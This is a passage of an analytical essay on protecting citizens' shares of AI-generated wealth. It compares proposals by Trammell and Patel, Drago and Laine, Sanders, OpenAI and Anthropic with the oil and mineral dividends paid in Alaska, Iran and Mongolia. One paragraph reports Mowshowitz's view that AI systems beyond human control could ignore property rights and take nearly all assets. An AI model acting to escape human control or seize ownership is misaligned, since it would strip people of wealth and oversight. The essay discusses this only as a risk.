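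Giving everyone an equal share at the start wouldn't keep ownership equal. Suppose two citizens begin with the same assets, which return 20 percent a year after tax. One reinvests everything and the other spends half of her return. After 30 years, the first has nearly 14 times as much as the second. Trammell and Patel also expect the rich to earn higher returns, partly because private companies often admit only large investors. They propose progressive taxes on capital, and suggest that a government might have to limit how fast poorer people could spend down the assets they and their heirs would always need.

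They want to redistribute capital itself, and not only income, for a political reason. Without that reason, they argue, the state might as well own everything and share out the proceeds. They believe democracy could outlast the need for human labour, because power can also come from being able to cause destruction. They hope people could have enough of this power to demand a say in government, but not enough to devastate the world. This is a dangerous basis for democracy. A government that feared attacks would have a strong reason to watch everyone, and a person who could make a virus could threaten people with it without owning any shares.

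The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, objects that Trammell and Patel assume human property rights will survive once AI systems outperform people at everything. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on those rights to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea. If AI systems could own property, Mowshowitz expects them to end up with nearly all of it, since they would invest better than people. If people kept control of AI, he thinks a very small tax could support everyone in great comfort, but people with no leverage would live on charity.

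In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) disputes the narrower claims that labour's share of income would fall to zero and that a global progressive tax on capital would then be almost the only way to prevent extreme inequality. According to Mowshowitz, part of his reply concerns how much less people would invest if governments taxed capital.

Mowshowitz is right that a share register would not restrain AI systems that no human authority could control. Neither would a constitution or an election, so the objection doesn't favour design A over design B. The choice between them matters if only a few people control AI. Those few might respect property because taking shares from 10 million people would weaken the rules that protected their own large holdings, but they could also write rules that protected only large owners.

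### Keeping people useful

Drago and Laine would rather preserve people's economic leverage than try to replace it. They want to spread AI itself, so that people can use it to keep earning money. For the next few years, they favour AI tools that make workers more productive over systems that replace them. They also want people and small businesses to have cheap open models, their own computing power and control over their data.

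They accept that this won't last forever, and imagine that each person will eventually have AI agents trained to follow that person's values and judgement. The agents would earn money for the person, and the state would tax the person's income instead of the agents' activities. This would be design B with a personal AI in place of shares. They would also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards, which would block one of the ways Mowshowitz expects people to lose their property.

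If this worked, citizens would keep the leverage that shares can't replace. But a personal AI might earn nearly as much without the person's help. Suppose a woman's AI earns $100 a day, and $5 of that comes from her advice. A company could run a similar AI without her and earn $95, so she could bargain for only the $5 her advice adds. She could keep more if she owned data or hardware that the company couldn't get elsewhere, but then her income would depend on property again.

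Commercial incentives also work against the plan. In April 2025, Drago and Laine were encouraged by the success of a coding tool that left the programmer in charge. The leading companies have since put much of their effort into agents that work alone. Even a delay of a few years could be valuable, though, because people could use their remaining bargaining power to obtain shares or stronger legal rights.

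Drago and Laine suggest that governments prepare to share the wealth, either through a public fund that holds stakes in highly automated companies and has to pay citizens a fixed percentage, or through a constitutional duty to meet people's basic needs. They also want campaign finance reform, faster courts and AI tools that help citizens track what the government does. These last three measures would protect a dividend in design A or design B, because they make it harder for a government to take the money and stay in office.

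### What a safeguard would need

The protection that any plan offers depends on five features of its design:

| Feature | Weaker protection | Stronger protection |
|---|---|---|
| Title | A ministry's list of people to pay | Shares in citizens' own names, on a register the government doesn't run |
| Control | No votes, or votes cast by a government appointee | Votes citizens cast themselves or give to a trustee they can replace |
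| Revocability | A majority in parliament can cancel the claim in a day | A constitutional rule that independent courts enforce |
| The state's other revenue | Company taxes, oil or AI assets of its own | Mostly taxes on citizens' dividends, which parliament must renew |
| Timing | After most people have lost their jobs | While the government still needs workers and taxpayers |

A constitutional rule offers little protection if a government can easily change it. In Hungary, Orbán's party won two-thirds of the seats in a single election and used them to write a new constitution. In Norway, parliament can't vote on a proposed constitutional amendment until after the next election, so voters get a chance to stop it.

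The state's other revenue is easy to overlook because it lies outside the plan. Citizens could hold secure shares that paid $10,000 a year and still have no influence as taxpayers if the government earned $200 billion from its own AI systems.

Sandbu thinks governments are most likely to adopt direct distribution when the wealth is new, when outsiders are challenging an established elite, or after an upheaval such as a war. AI wealth is new almost everywhere, which favours acting early. But a country that acts early might give its citizens shares in the wrong companies. If competition made AI cheap, the profits could go to chipmakers or landowners instead, so a claim on a broad range of the country's capital would be safer than shares in today's leading AI companies.

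## What happened where resource money was paid directly to citizens?

Alaska, Iran and Mongolia have each paid cash to almost everyone from oil or mineral wealth. The payments raised incomes, and in Alaska they probably got more people to vote. There is little evidence that they made people watch the government more closely. In all three places, the government later cut the payments or let inflation shrink them. The closest to an exception was in Mongolia, where citizens who held shares in a coal company began asking how managers ran it.

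### How Alaska got its dividend

In 1969 oil companies paid Alaska $900 million for drilling rights at Prudhoe Bay, and the legislature spent the money within a few years. Alaskans set up the Permanent Fund in 1976 because they believed politicians had squandered an earlier windfall, according to *Giving Money Away* (Gillies, 2010). A constitutional amendment requires the state to put at least a quarter of its mineral royalties and some other resource income into the fund. The government can invest this principal but can't spend it unless voters change the constitution again.

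The fund's earnings have much less protection. According to Anchorage Daily News' *Alaska Supreme Court upholds Gov. Walker’s 2016 veto* (2017), the amendment sends them to the state's general account "unless otherwise provided by law". It doesn't guarantee a dividend. The legislature created one by ordinary law in 1980 with the support of Governor Jay Hammond, who wanted residents to have a personal reason to stop politicians from raiding the fund. The first version paid more to people who had lived in Alaska longer. The US Supreme Court struck that down, so in 1982 every resident got the same $1,000.

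The law sets the dividend by a formula, which is roughly

$$\text{dividend} = \frac{0.5 \times \text{the fund's average yearly income over five years}}{\text{number of eligible residents}}.$$

If the fund earned an average of $2.4 billion a year and 600,000 people qualified, each would get $2,000. Averaging over five years stops one bad year in the stock market from wiping out the payment. Under the formula, the dividend ranged from $331 in 1984 to $2,072 in 2015.

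Hammond's plan seems to have worked for the fund itself, which grew from a first deposit of $734,000 to $91.9 billion by mid-2026, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). The Canadian province of Alberta also set up an oil fund in 1976 but paid no regular dividend. It stopped making regular deposits of resource revenue in 1987, and its fund is now less than a third the size of Alaska's. Alaska's dividend may explain some of the difference, but so may its constitution, which requires the state to keep making deposits. Norway's fund pays no dividend and has grown far larger than either.

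### The veto

Oil prices collapsed in 2014 and 2015, and Alaska's government ran short of money. In May 2016 the legislature approved an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends, as the formula required. In June Governor Bill Walker used his veto to cut this to $695.65 million. The Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017) records that legislators met in July but did not vote on overriding the veto. Each eligible Alaskan got $1,022, about half of what they had expected. The Associated Press (2017) reported that Walker called the cut "by far" his hardest decision as governor and said that without it there might be no dividends in future.

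Bill Wielechowski, a state senator, sued with two former legislators. They argued that the amendment and the dividend law together took the money out of the normal budget, so the state had to pay it automatically and the governor had nothing to veto. The state's lawyers replied that the constitution forbids reserving revenue for a particular purpose. The court agreed with the state. Courthouse News quotes Justice Daniel Winfree, who wrote the opinion, as saying that the merits of the dividend could not settle the case. The court held that the legislature's use of the fund's income is "subject to normal appropriation and veto budgetary processes".

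The dividend law was not repealed, but it was no longer binding. The plaintiffs complained in Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto* that both the governor and the legislature could now ignore it, and they have. In 2018 the legislature began taking about 5 percent of the fund's value each year and dividing it between dividends and public services. For 2025 the next governor, Mike Dunleavy, proposed a dividend of about $3,900, in line with the formula, but legislators set it at $1,000.

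They chose $1,000 again in 2026, plus $200 to help with energy bills. Newsroom America's *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026) reports nearly 600,000 recipients, which brings the total to about $720 million. In its latest financial year the fund sent the state $3.8 billion, about two-thirds of the revenue that legislators can spend as they like. So Alaska's government now depends mainly on investment income, and it can spend whatever it doesn't pay out as dividends. This is close to design A, the hypothetical country where the state owns the assets and pays citizens out of the income, except that Alaska's constitution also locks the assets.

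The lock on the principal also fails to protect it from inflation, because it covers only the dollar amount. The legislature used to add some of each year's earnings to the principal to make up for inflation. *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (Alaska News, 2026) reports that the fund earned that amount in the year to June 2026 and, for the second year in a row, moved none of its earnings into the principal. Those earnings are still in the fund, but a simple majority of legislators can spend them.

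### Did voters defend the dividend?

Alaskans defended their dividend for a long time. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could use some of the fund's earnings to balance the budget after paying dividends, and 83 percent said no. People usually described any attempt to end the dividend as political suicide, which probably helps explain why no governor cut it during earlier budget shortfalls.

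After the veto, voters had several chances to punish the people responsible. Walker was trailing badly when he dropped out of the 2018 election, and Dunleavy won after promising to pay the full dividend and what people had missed. In 2020, Republican primary voters defeated the president of the state senate, Cathy Giessel, who had opposed paying the full formula.

But voters never got the formula back. In 2019, to make room for a large dividend, Dunleavy vetoed more than $400 million of spending, including about 40 percent of the state's contribution to its university. Tens of thousands of people signed a petition to recall him, and he reversed some of the cuts. Giessel won her seat back in 2022. That year about 70 percent of voters also rejected a constitutional convention, which some supporters wanted to use to guarantee the dividend. Many who voted against it feared what else a convention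 might change.

It is unclear whether this was a failure of accountability. Politicians may have taken money that voters wanted to keep. Or voters may have wanted both a large dividend and a good university, and the legislature's compromise was close to what most of them would have accepted. Either way, the state did not follow its own law, even though the payment was popular and went to every voter.

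When Walker ran for governor again in 2026, he proposed ending the dividend in return for a single payment of $10,000 per person (Stone, June 2026, *Best solution to Alaska’s PFD ‘gorilla’ is to end the program*). That would cost about $6 billion, a fifteenth of the fund. If money earns 5 percent a year, a permanent annual dividend of $1,000 is worth $20,000, so Alaskans would get half of what they gave up. But someone who expected legislators to abolish the dividend within 14 years would do better to take the $10,000. Alaskans could not each turn down the offer, as shareholders could, because the legislature could accept it for everyone.

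### Taxes, services and the rest of the budget

Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980, after oil revenue had made it unnecessary. The state paid its first dividend two years later, so the dividend can't be why the tax was abolished. Alaska has no state sales tax either, although many towns have one. Gillies writes that the dividend is therefore most residents' main financial dealing with the state.

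Gillies quotes the Alaskan economist Scott Goldsmith, who reported in 2002 that some people thought many residents cared about nothing in public affairs except the size of their cheque. The World Bank economist Shantayanan Devarajan and two colleagues likewise saw growing apathy about how the state spent its money. If they are right, the dividend gave people little reason to watch anything but the fund. But these are impressions, and nobody seems to have measured how closely Alaskans followed the budget before and after 1982. The reaction to Dunleavy's cuts suggests that Alaskans do notice when services they use are at risk.

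Since 2016, Alaska has cut the dividend instead of imposing a tax. The veto cost each person about $980, or $3,900 for a family of four. That was nearly 8 percent of the income of a family earning $50,000 and less than 1 percent for one earning $500,000. An income tax would have fallen mainly on the richer family. Keithley (2026) makes this complaint on behalf of middle- and lower-income families in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska’s response*. Keithley campaigns for the dividend, but the arithmetic is sound. In 2017 the state house passed an income tax, and the senate rejected it.

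Surveys suggest that Alaskans might have accepted higher taxes, though the state has still not imposed them. Route Fifty's *When You Give Alaskans a Universal Basic Income, They Still Keep Working* (2018) reports that public support for the dividend had deepened over a generation, even when keeping it might mean higher taxes. The dividend may therefore have made Alaskans more willing to pay tax, which is roughly what its defenders would hope.

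Fifty years after Alaskans created the fund, their school budgets still depend partly on the price of oil. In September 2026 the state announced an extra $115 million for schools from a surplus of nearly $600 million in oil revenue, which *Alaska schools set to receive $115M in war-driven oil revenue bonus* (Smith, 2026) attributes to war.

### More people voted

The best evidence that the dividend changed politics is about voter turnout. Loeffler, in *Does a universal basic income affect voter turnout?*, compared Alaska with other states in the November elections from 1978 to 2000, using a method called "difference in differences", which compares changes in turnout rather than its level. If turnout rose by 2 points in Alaska after 1982 while it fell by 3 points in similar states, the estimated effect of the dividend would be 5 points. Loeffler found a significant increase in turnout that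 lasted for almost 20 years.

Only one state had a dividend, so the effect could have come from anything else that changed in Alaska in the early 1980s, including the end of the income tax and an oil boom that brought in new residents.

James, Rivera and Smith (2022) avoided much of this problem by using changes in the size of the dividend, which arrives about a month before election day. A 10 percent increase in the dividend, or $182, raised turnout in elections for governor by 1.4 percentage points. The effect was concentrated among poor people, young people and racial minorities. There was little sign that the money made it easier to get to the polls, so they think it made people with low incomes less apathetic.

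Those are the people who vote least and would probably lose most if AI replaced their jobs, so this counts in favour of dividends. But a government could also reduce turnout among poorer voters by cutting the payment. Nor does higher turnout necessarily hold politicians to account. In 2022 legislators approved a payment of $3,284, the largest in Alaska's history before adjusting for inflation, and it arrived weeks before Governor Dunleavy won re-election. Some of the extra voters may have backed him out of gratitude for the money.

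### Iran paid everyone, under an autocracy

Iran's payments were much larger relative to incomes. For decades the government had shared out oil wealth by keeping fuel cheap. Petrol cost about 10 US cents a litre, and 70 percent of the benefit went to the richest 30 percent, who used more fuel. In December 2010 the government raised the prices of fuel, electricity, water and bread, some to 20 times their previous level, and gave most of the proceeds back in cash.

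According to Karshenas and Tabatabai (2019), in *Universal Basic Income by Default*, the payments became universal almost by accident. The government had planned to exclude the richest 30 percent, and asked households to report their incomes. So many people objected to the group they had been put in that the government dropped the plan and paid everyone the same 455,000 rials ($45) a month. The money went to heads of households, about nine in ten of them men. An average family's payments equaled two-thirds of the minimum wage.

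Iran's parliament had passed a law that implied a payment of no more than about $17. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad's government got around this limit by waiting nine months, then imposing much of a year's permitted price rises within three months and paying out the proceeds over the same period. It could not sustain payments at that level. In the first year they came to 6.1 percent of GDP, and the office that made them ran a deficit of a quarter of its budget, which the central bank covered.

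Early on, poverty and inequality fell, and researchers found no sign that poorer people worked less. The price rises passed without the riots that often follow much smaller ones, as Economic Research Forum's *Iran’s Subsidy Reform from Promise to Disappointment* (2014) notes. Only eighteen months earlier, the disputed election of 2009 had brought huge crowds into the streets. Brookings' *Iran*, a commentary from early 2011, describes a day in February when thousands of people marched for the opposition in Tehran while, a few blocks away, a smaller crowd protested because the government had lost their applications for the payment. It suggests that the money distracted most Iranians from national politics, as the spending effect would predict, but offers no way to test this.

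Iranians were then quite successful at defending the payments, given that they lived under an autocracy. In 2016 a new law required the government to remove about 24 million recipients. It removed only 5 million, and restored 1.5 million of them after complaints. It planned to remove millions more in 2018 but abandoned the plan after protests in about a hundred cities that January.

They could not defend what the money would buy. The payment stayed at 455,000 rials while prices rose, so its real value in a given year was

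$$\frac{455{,}000}{\text{price level, with } 2010 = 1}.$$

By 2017 prices were 3.31 times their 2010 level, so the payment bought only 30 percent of what it had at first. By the end of 2018 it was worth less than $5 at the market exchange rate. Karshenas and Tabatabai describe this as a policy of letting the programme bleed to death. The government did not have to announce a cut or remove anyone from the list of recipients. Sanctions caused much of the inflation, but the government could have raised the payment and chose not to.

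Iran's payments didn't make the government accountable, and they didn't prevent unrest permanently. In November 2019 the government raised petrol prices again and promised to compensate about 60 million people. Protests broke out anyway, and Amnesty International counted more than 300 people killed by the security forces. The government has since added food vouchers. *Iran Regime's Unfulfilled Food Voucher Promises Leave Millions Facing Exclusion* (Miller, 2026), published by an opposition outlet, reports that the government has delayed a promised increase in the vouchers while food prices soar, and that 15 million people may lose their eligibility.

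### Mongolia's election promises

In Mongolia, a democracy, political parties competed to promise voters the most money. During the 2008 election campaign, the Democratic Party offered every citizen 1 million tugrik from mining. The Mongolian People's Party called this unaffordable, then offered 1.5 million and won. The Natural Resource Governance Institute's *Mining Lessons From Mongolia's Many Revenue-Sharing Experiments* reports that a new Human Development Fund paid each person 21,000 tugrik a month, then worth about $17, between 2010 and 2012. At that rate, paying each citizen the promised 1.5 million would have taken about six years.

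Mining revenue could not cover even this. In 2012 the Human Development Fund spent up to 18 percent of government revenue, collected about half that amount from mining and borrowed the rest. After the 2012 election the government went back to paying only for children. When it closed the fund in 2016, it passed debts of more than 1 trillion tugrik to a new fund, which took three years to clear them.

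Mongolia's cash payments reduced poverty, but few people missed them when they ended. *Resources to cash* (Yeung and Howes, 2015) cites polls that asked Mongolians how the country should use its mining wealth. At most 25 percent chose handing it out directly, and by 2014 fewer than 10 percent did. Many had come to see the payments as wasteful and as an abuse of elections, and parliament changed the election law to stop parties from promising them. In a sense, then, voters held politicians to account by turning against the payments.

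### Shares in a coal company

In 2011 the government also gave every citizen 1,072 shares in Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi, a state company with a huge coal deposit. Dulguun says in *“Resource Nationalism 2.0” Is at Our Doorstep* that the parties did this because they could not pay the cash they had promised.

A ban on selling the shares to other citizens protected people from private buyers, but the government kept offering to take the shares back, partly to hand out cash before elections. Old people gave up theirs for 1 million tugrik just before the 2012 election. Students could exchange half of theirs for tuition fees. Before the 2016 election, the government bought up to a third of anyone's shares for about 300,000 tugrik. By 2020, only about a third of Mongolians, 1.08 million people, still had all 1,072 shares.

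Citizens who kept their shares were better placed to question the company. A movement named after the 1,072 shares demanded open shareholder meetings, dividends and detailed accounts, and the company set up an information centre and a hotline. In December 2022, thousands of people protested in freezing weather over allegations that officials and businessmen had stolen coal on its way to China. The government appointed a special representative to the company and began selling the company's coal more openly. Dividends later reached about 350,000 tugrik per person.

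This is probably the best real example of ownership making people watch how a resource is managed, but there are other possible explanations. Mongolians were also angry about inflation and corruption in general, and might have protested over stolen coal even if they had owned no shares. Higher exports to China would have raised profits under any management. The shareholders' leverage was also political, since the state held almost 85 percent of the shares and could outvote them. GoGo Mongolia reported that when the 350,000 tugrik was ready, the government decided to pay it in three instalments in winter because it was worried about inflation.

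Mongolia's latest plan falls between paying citizens and giving them an asset. Under a law of April 2024, every citizen has a savings account that holds part of the dividends from mining companies. The Ministry of Labour and Social Protection's *Every Citizen in Mongolia Now Has an Accumulation Account* puts the first deposit at 135,000 tugrik. People can see their balance online but can spend it only on purposes the law allows, such as health and education. Adiya, in *Inside Mongolia’s Sovereign Wealth Fund Overhaul*, reports a target of 10 million tugrik per person by 2030. If every annual deposit were the same size as the first, reaching that target would take more than 70 years.

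### Oil to Cash

None of these schemes followed the plan that economists have argued for most carefully. Moss, Lambert and Majerowicz (2015), in *Oil to Cash*, propose that poor countries with new oil or minerals should do three things:

1. Put the revenue in a separate fund with public accounts.
2. Pay equal dividends to every citizen, on a fixed schedule and by a clear rule.
3. Tax part of the dividend, and use the system that delivers it to build up broader taxation.

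Moss and colleagues give the example of a country of 10 million people with $1 billion of resource revenue. The government keeps half and pays out the rest, so each person gets $50. It then takes back 20 percent in tax, leaving each person with $40. They accept that paying people and then taxing them looks inefficient, but they think taxes create a bond between citizens and the state that a payment alone can't.

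In this example, though, the government still gets most of its money without asking anyone. If it pays out a fraction $d$ of the revenue and taxes the dividends at rate $t$, the share of its resource budget that comes from taxing citizens is

$$\frac{td}{(1-d)+td}.$$

With $d = 0.5$ and $t = 0.2$, taxes on citizens provide $100 million of the government's $600 million, or 17 percent. A government that paid out everything and taxed back 60 percent would also have $600 million, all of it from citizens. Gillies similarly argues that a government that keeps most of its oil money has little reason to build a tax system, and that a government willing to give it all away is very hard to find.

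No country appears to have adopted the third step, taxing the payments, as a way of making government accountable. Yeung and Howes wrote in 2015 that neither Alaska nor Mongolia had taxed its payments or changed its tax system because of them. Alaskans owe federal income tax on the dividend, but that money goes to the federal government and gives Alaska's government no reason to answer to them. Iran's law exempted the payments from income tax. The closest case is Mongolia's coal shares. The coal company announced a 2025 dividend of 65.55 tugrik a share, or 70,270 for a holder of 1,072 shares, and *ETT to payout 2025 dividends to shareholders by April 30* (Oyun-Erdene, 2026) reports that each would receive 63,242 after tax. The 10 percent tax is deducted before people receive the money, and it raises very little.

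The central claim of Oil to Cash remains untested, and the Center for Global Development, where Moss developed the idea, lists the work as concluded. Yeung and Howes doubt the idea would succeed in poor countries, because most people there work outside the formal economy and would not pay the tax.

### Would rulers give the money away?

The main political objection to Oil to Cash is that a ruler who can steal oil money, or use it to reward supporters, has little reason to hand it to everyone. When Gillies raised the idea with a state official in Nigeria's oil region, he laughed and said "you can’t just run away from the corruption". Gillies thinks leaders will distribute the money only when they value the support of the majority more than that of the insiders who would otherwise get it. Like Sandbu, she thinks this could happen when revenue is new or after a war. She also thinks it possible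 in a competitive democracy or under a leader who wants to be remembered well. The countries that most need to take oil money away from officials are therefore among the least likely to do it.

In 2008, Muammar Gaddafi, who had held power in Libya since 1969, announced that he would distribute almost all of the country's oil income and abolish most of the government, but he backed down. Gillies takes this as a sign that even an autocrat can't easily overturn the system of favours around him.

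The three cases fit the critics' view fairly well. Alaska and Mongolia were democracies, and in both the resource revenue was new or growing fast. Iran was an autocracy and still paid nearly everyone, but the payments replaced cheap fuel, a benefit that Iranians already had and would have fought to keep. The government did not give up money that insiders had been living on.

Gillies also questions whether people who get a dividend will push for honest government or only for a bigger dividend. Mongolia's parties in 2008 plainly expected voters to push only for a bigger dividend, but the coal shareholders' demand for accounts is some evidence that people will push for honest government.

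### What people held, and who could change it

| Case | What people had | Who could change it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska's fund | No personal share; a constitutional ban on spending the principal | Two-thirds of legislators and a majority of voters | Nobody has spent the principal, but the state has stopped protecting it from inflation |
| Alaska's dividend | A payment set by ordinary law | The governor or a majority of legislators | The governor halved it in 2016, the court allowed this, and legislators still ignore the formula |
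| Iran's payments | A payment | The government | Protests stopped most exclusions, but inflation destroyed the value |
| Mongolia's cash payments | A payment promised in an election | The government | The government ended them after two years, with little resistance |
| Mongolia's coal shares | Shares in citizens' names, which only the state could buy | The government, as majority owner | Most people gave up some shares; others demanded accounts and dividends |

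Constitutional protection has held up best, but in Alaska it covers the state's asset, not citizens' income from it. Mongolia's shares have lasted longer than its cash payments, although state buybacks reduced citizens' holdings. Five arrangements in three places are too few to prove a rule, but none of them suggests that a payment by itself is secure.

People resisted most strongly when a loss was sudden and it was clear who had caused it, as with Walker's veto or a list of excluded families in Iran. They did much less about slow losses, as when prices rose while Iran's payment stayed the same, or when Alaska's legislators kept setting the dividend below what the formula called for. A government that wanted to take back an AI dividend could leave the amount unchanged as the rest of the economy grew.

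In 2011 Iran's payments came to about 80 percent of what the poorest tenth of rural households spent, but those households could not stop inflation from wiping out most of the payments' value. People might fight harder for a payment they need to live on than an Alaskan with a job would for the dividend, but the Iranian case shows that needing the money is not always enough to protect it.

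## How do the AI wealth-sharing plans of 2025 and 2026 measure up?

Politicians, AI companies and academics proposed many ways to share AI wealth in 2025 and 2026. Most plans would give the government an asset or a tax, then leave later governments to decide how much citizens get. That may be good welfare policy, but it is weak protection against an unaccountable government. A savings scheme for American children holds the money that a government would find hardest to take back, but the sums are small.

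How well a plan would protect citizens depends largely on who owns the assets, who votes the shares, who can stop the payments, and whether the government would come to depend on AI revenue. Most sponsors have other aims, such as fairness, jobs or public support for AI.

### Half of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the US Senate in June 2026. It covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from large AI models, data centres, AI chips or advanced robotics. Each would pay a one-time tax in new shares that gave the government half the company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the government, halving existing shareholders' stakes. If it issued more shares later, it would owe the government an equal number. A company with other lines of business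 would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business.

The shares would go into a trust fund inside the Treasury, so citizens would own none of them in their own names. A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would cast all the votes and appoint as many directors to each company's board as the shares allowed. Shareholders could not sue those directors for putting worker welfare, public safety or the environment ahead of profit. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter.

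Founders could not get around this with shares that carry extra votes, because the government would receive the same mix of shares as already existed. Suppose a founder has 10 million shares with ten votes each, and other investors have 90 million with one vote each. The founder controls 53 percent of the votes. After the tax, the government has 50 percent and the founder has 26 percent. Nobody could win a shareholder vote against the commission, but the commission would need at least one other shareholder's support to win one.

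The commission would be less independent than its name suggests. The president would choose its members from lists written by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. Sanders's office calls the lists bipartisan, but the two leaders would only have to consult senior members of both parties, and only for five of the seven seats. If one party held the White House and both chambers, its leaders would pick every candidate, though no more than four commissioners could belong to the same party. The first seven commissioners' five-year terms would also end at about the same time, so one president could replace the whole commission.

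The president could dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Members of the Federal Trade Commission have the same protection, but in September 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove one while her case continued. A president who wanted the votes of half the AI industry would have a strong reason to challenge the rule again.

Citizens' payments under Sanders's AI wealth fund bill would have even less protection than Alaska's dividend, which at least has a formula, even if legislators ignore it. In a press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, his office estimates that paying out 5 percent of the fund a year could give everyone in America more than $1,000. But the bill only authorises Congress to appropriate that money, and nobody would be paid unless Congress also passed a separate appropriation.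 Congress could also lawfully spend the whole sum on health care, education or housing and leave nothing for cash payments.

The source of the cash is also unclear. Paying out five percent of $7 trillion would take $350 billion a year. If Nvidia paid out all of its current profit, the government's half would be about $130 billion. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter and would have nothing to add. The bill allows payments without share sales, but the fund would probably have to sell some shares or press the companies for dividends.

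Sanders defends the bill on grounds of fairness and democratic control. He argues that AI companies built their models from the writing, art and conversation of the whole public, so the public should share in the profits. He also wants Americans to be able to slow AI down, and objects to a few billionaires deciding its future. This second argument is about holding companies accountable, and he does not ask what would keep the government accountable once it owned half of them.

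His aims also conflict. Slowing AI down would shrink the payout, which is a percentage of the fund's market value. If the commission blocked a profitable but dangerous product and the fund lost a tenth of its value, the annual payout would fall by $35 billion, or about $100 per person.

Critics worry about putting government directors on every board. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, argues that directors with the same instructions at rival companies would tend to act alike, and doubts that anyone could enforce the bill's ban on coordination. According to 鲍's *美国版“AI全民红利”？*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks warned that state ownership would speed up the merging of government and corporate power and could lead to a social credit system with pervasive surveillance. His concern is reasonable, though as a venture capitalist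 he has his own reasons to dislike the idea. For anyone who fears what a government could do with automated police, owning half the suppliers is unlikely to make them harder to get.

Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and Sanders or someone else would have to reintroduce it.

### Stakes offered by the companies

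OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in an April 2026 paper on industrial policy. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* quotes its aim of giving every citizen, including people who own no investments, a stake in AI-driven growth. The Decoder reports that the fund would hold long-term assets in AI companies and the wider economy, and The Financial Express adds that citizens would receive the proceeds.

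OpenAI describes the ideas in its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) as "intentionally early and exploratory" on the web page that introduces the paper. It bases its case on shared prosperity and acknowledges that the gains could end up with a few firms like itself. A fund that paid its returns directly to citizens would do little to reduce the government's dependence on taxpayers. But the fund would still own the assets, and Congress could change the payments by law.

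By July OpenAI was discussing a more concrete plan. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reports "very preliminary" talks about giving the government 5 percent of the company, with other AI companies giving similar stakes. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) gives OpenAI's valuation as $850 billion. At that valuation, the government's stake would be worth $42.5 billion, or about $125 for each American. Paying out 5 percent of the stake's value each year would give each person about $6 a year.

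A stake that small would not create a rentier state, but it could still affect how the government treats the company. Axios points out that officials deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model would have a financial interest in the decision. The talks became public days after Washington delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Tom's Hardware. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit; if so, a 5 percent stake would be a low price for it.

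President Trump likes the idea of public stakes but has never set out a plan. In June 2026 he promised to meet AI executives about it. *Trump Reveals Controversial Plan to Make Americans ‘Very Rich’* (Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell, 2026) reports that he told the Daily Signal the public would become "very rich", but the executives had reportedly not yet received invitations. Stan noted at the time that no legal mechanism existed. Trump was still offering few details in July, when *Trump hints at public ‘contribution’ from US AI firms, sparking speculation* (Chow, 2026) described him as hinting at a "contribution" from the companies. No deal appears to have followed by early December, though there has been little news of the talks since August.

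His administration's deals with chipmakers suggest what one might look like. In August 2025 the government took 9.9 percent of Intel by converting grants into shares. Tom's Hardware also reports that Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales to China in exchange for export licences. Neither deal gave citizens a payment or a share in their own names. In the Nvidia and AMD deal, the executive raised money by selling permission to trade, as kings did when they tried to avoid asking parliaments for taxes.

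The government agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, which addresses the fear that politicians would run the company, but it still has a financial interest in Intel. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a free-market think tank, told The Financial Express that such stakes leave a government "more focused on ensuring that its investment pays off" than on protecting the public. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) likewise points out that 2 percent of a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, so the government would gain by helping the company grow.

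### Accounts in people's own names

A different approach is to give people assets directly. Epoch AI, a research group, calls this "universal basic capital" and distinguishes it from a sovereign wealth fund, which the government owns. The United States already has a small version. Congress created "Trump Accounts" in 2025, and the government puts $1,000 into an account for each American baby born from 2025 to 2028, as Fortune (2025) reports. Michael and Susan Dell pledged another $6.25 billion, mostly for older children. The White House's *Landmark Dell Gift Supercharges Trump Accounts for America's Kids* (2025) calls this one of the largest direct investments ever made in American families.

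The money goes into funds that track the American stock market, where AI companies already make up a large share, and the child can't normally withdraw it before the year they turn eighteen. Congress could stop paying into new accounts, and the $1,000 deposits end with babies born in 2028 anyway. But each account belongs to the child, so seizing existing ones would mean taking private property from millions of families. The government earns nothing from the accounts beyond ordinary tax, so it can't come to depend on them for revenue.

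These plans do much less to give people control. The companies that manage the funds usually vote the shares. If $1,000 grew by 7 percent a year, it would be worth about $3,400 after 18 years. At a 5 percent yield, that would pay $170 a year, which is too little to live on for a week or to fund a political opposition.

In an economic policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposes making the accounts permanent and extending them to young people entering work, to workers whose jobs AI threatens, and eventually to all working-age adults. It suggests funding them partly with shares in AI companies. Anthropic would start while unemployment is still about 5 percent, because the accounts need years to grow before anyone depends on them. Starting then is also right politically, because people can still strike.

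But Anthropic would let people draw on the accounts for retraining, relocation and similar costs. This is good welfare policy, because people need money when they lose their jobs. It is a seriously flawed safeguard, though, because workers would spend their capital just as they lost their bargaining power. Limits on withdrawals would protect their future leverage but would cause hardship now, and it isn't obvious that someone with rent to pay should accept that trade.

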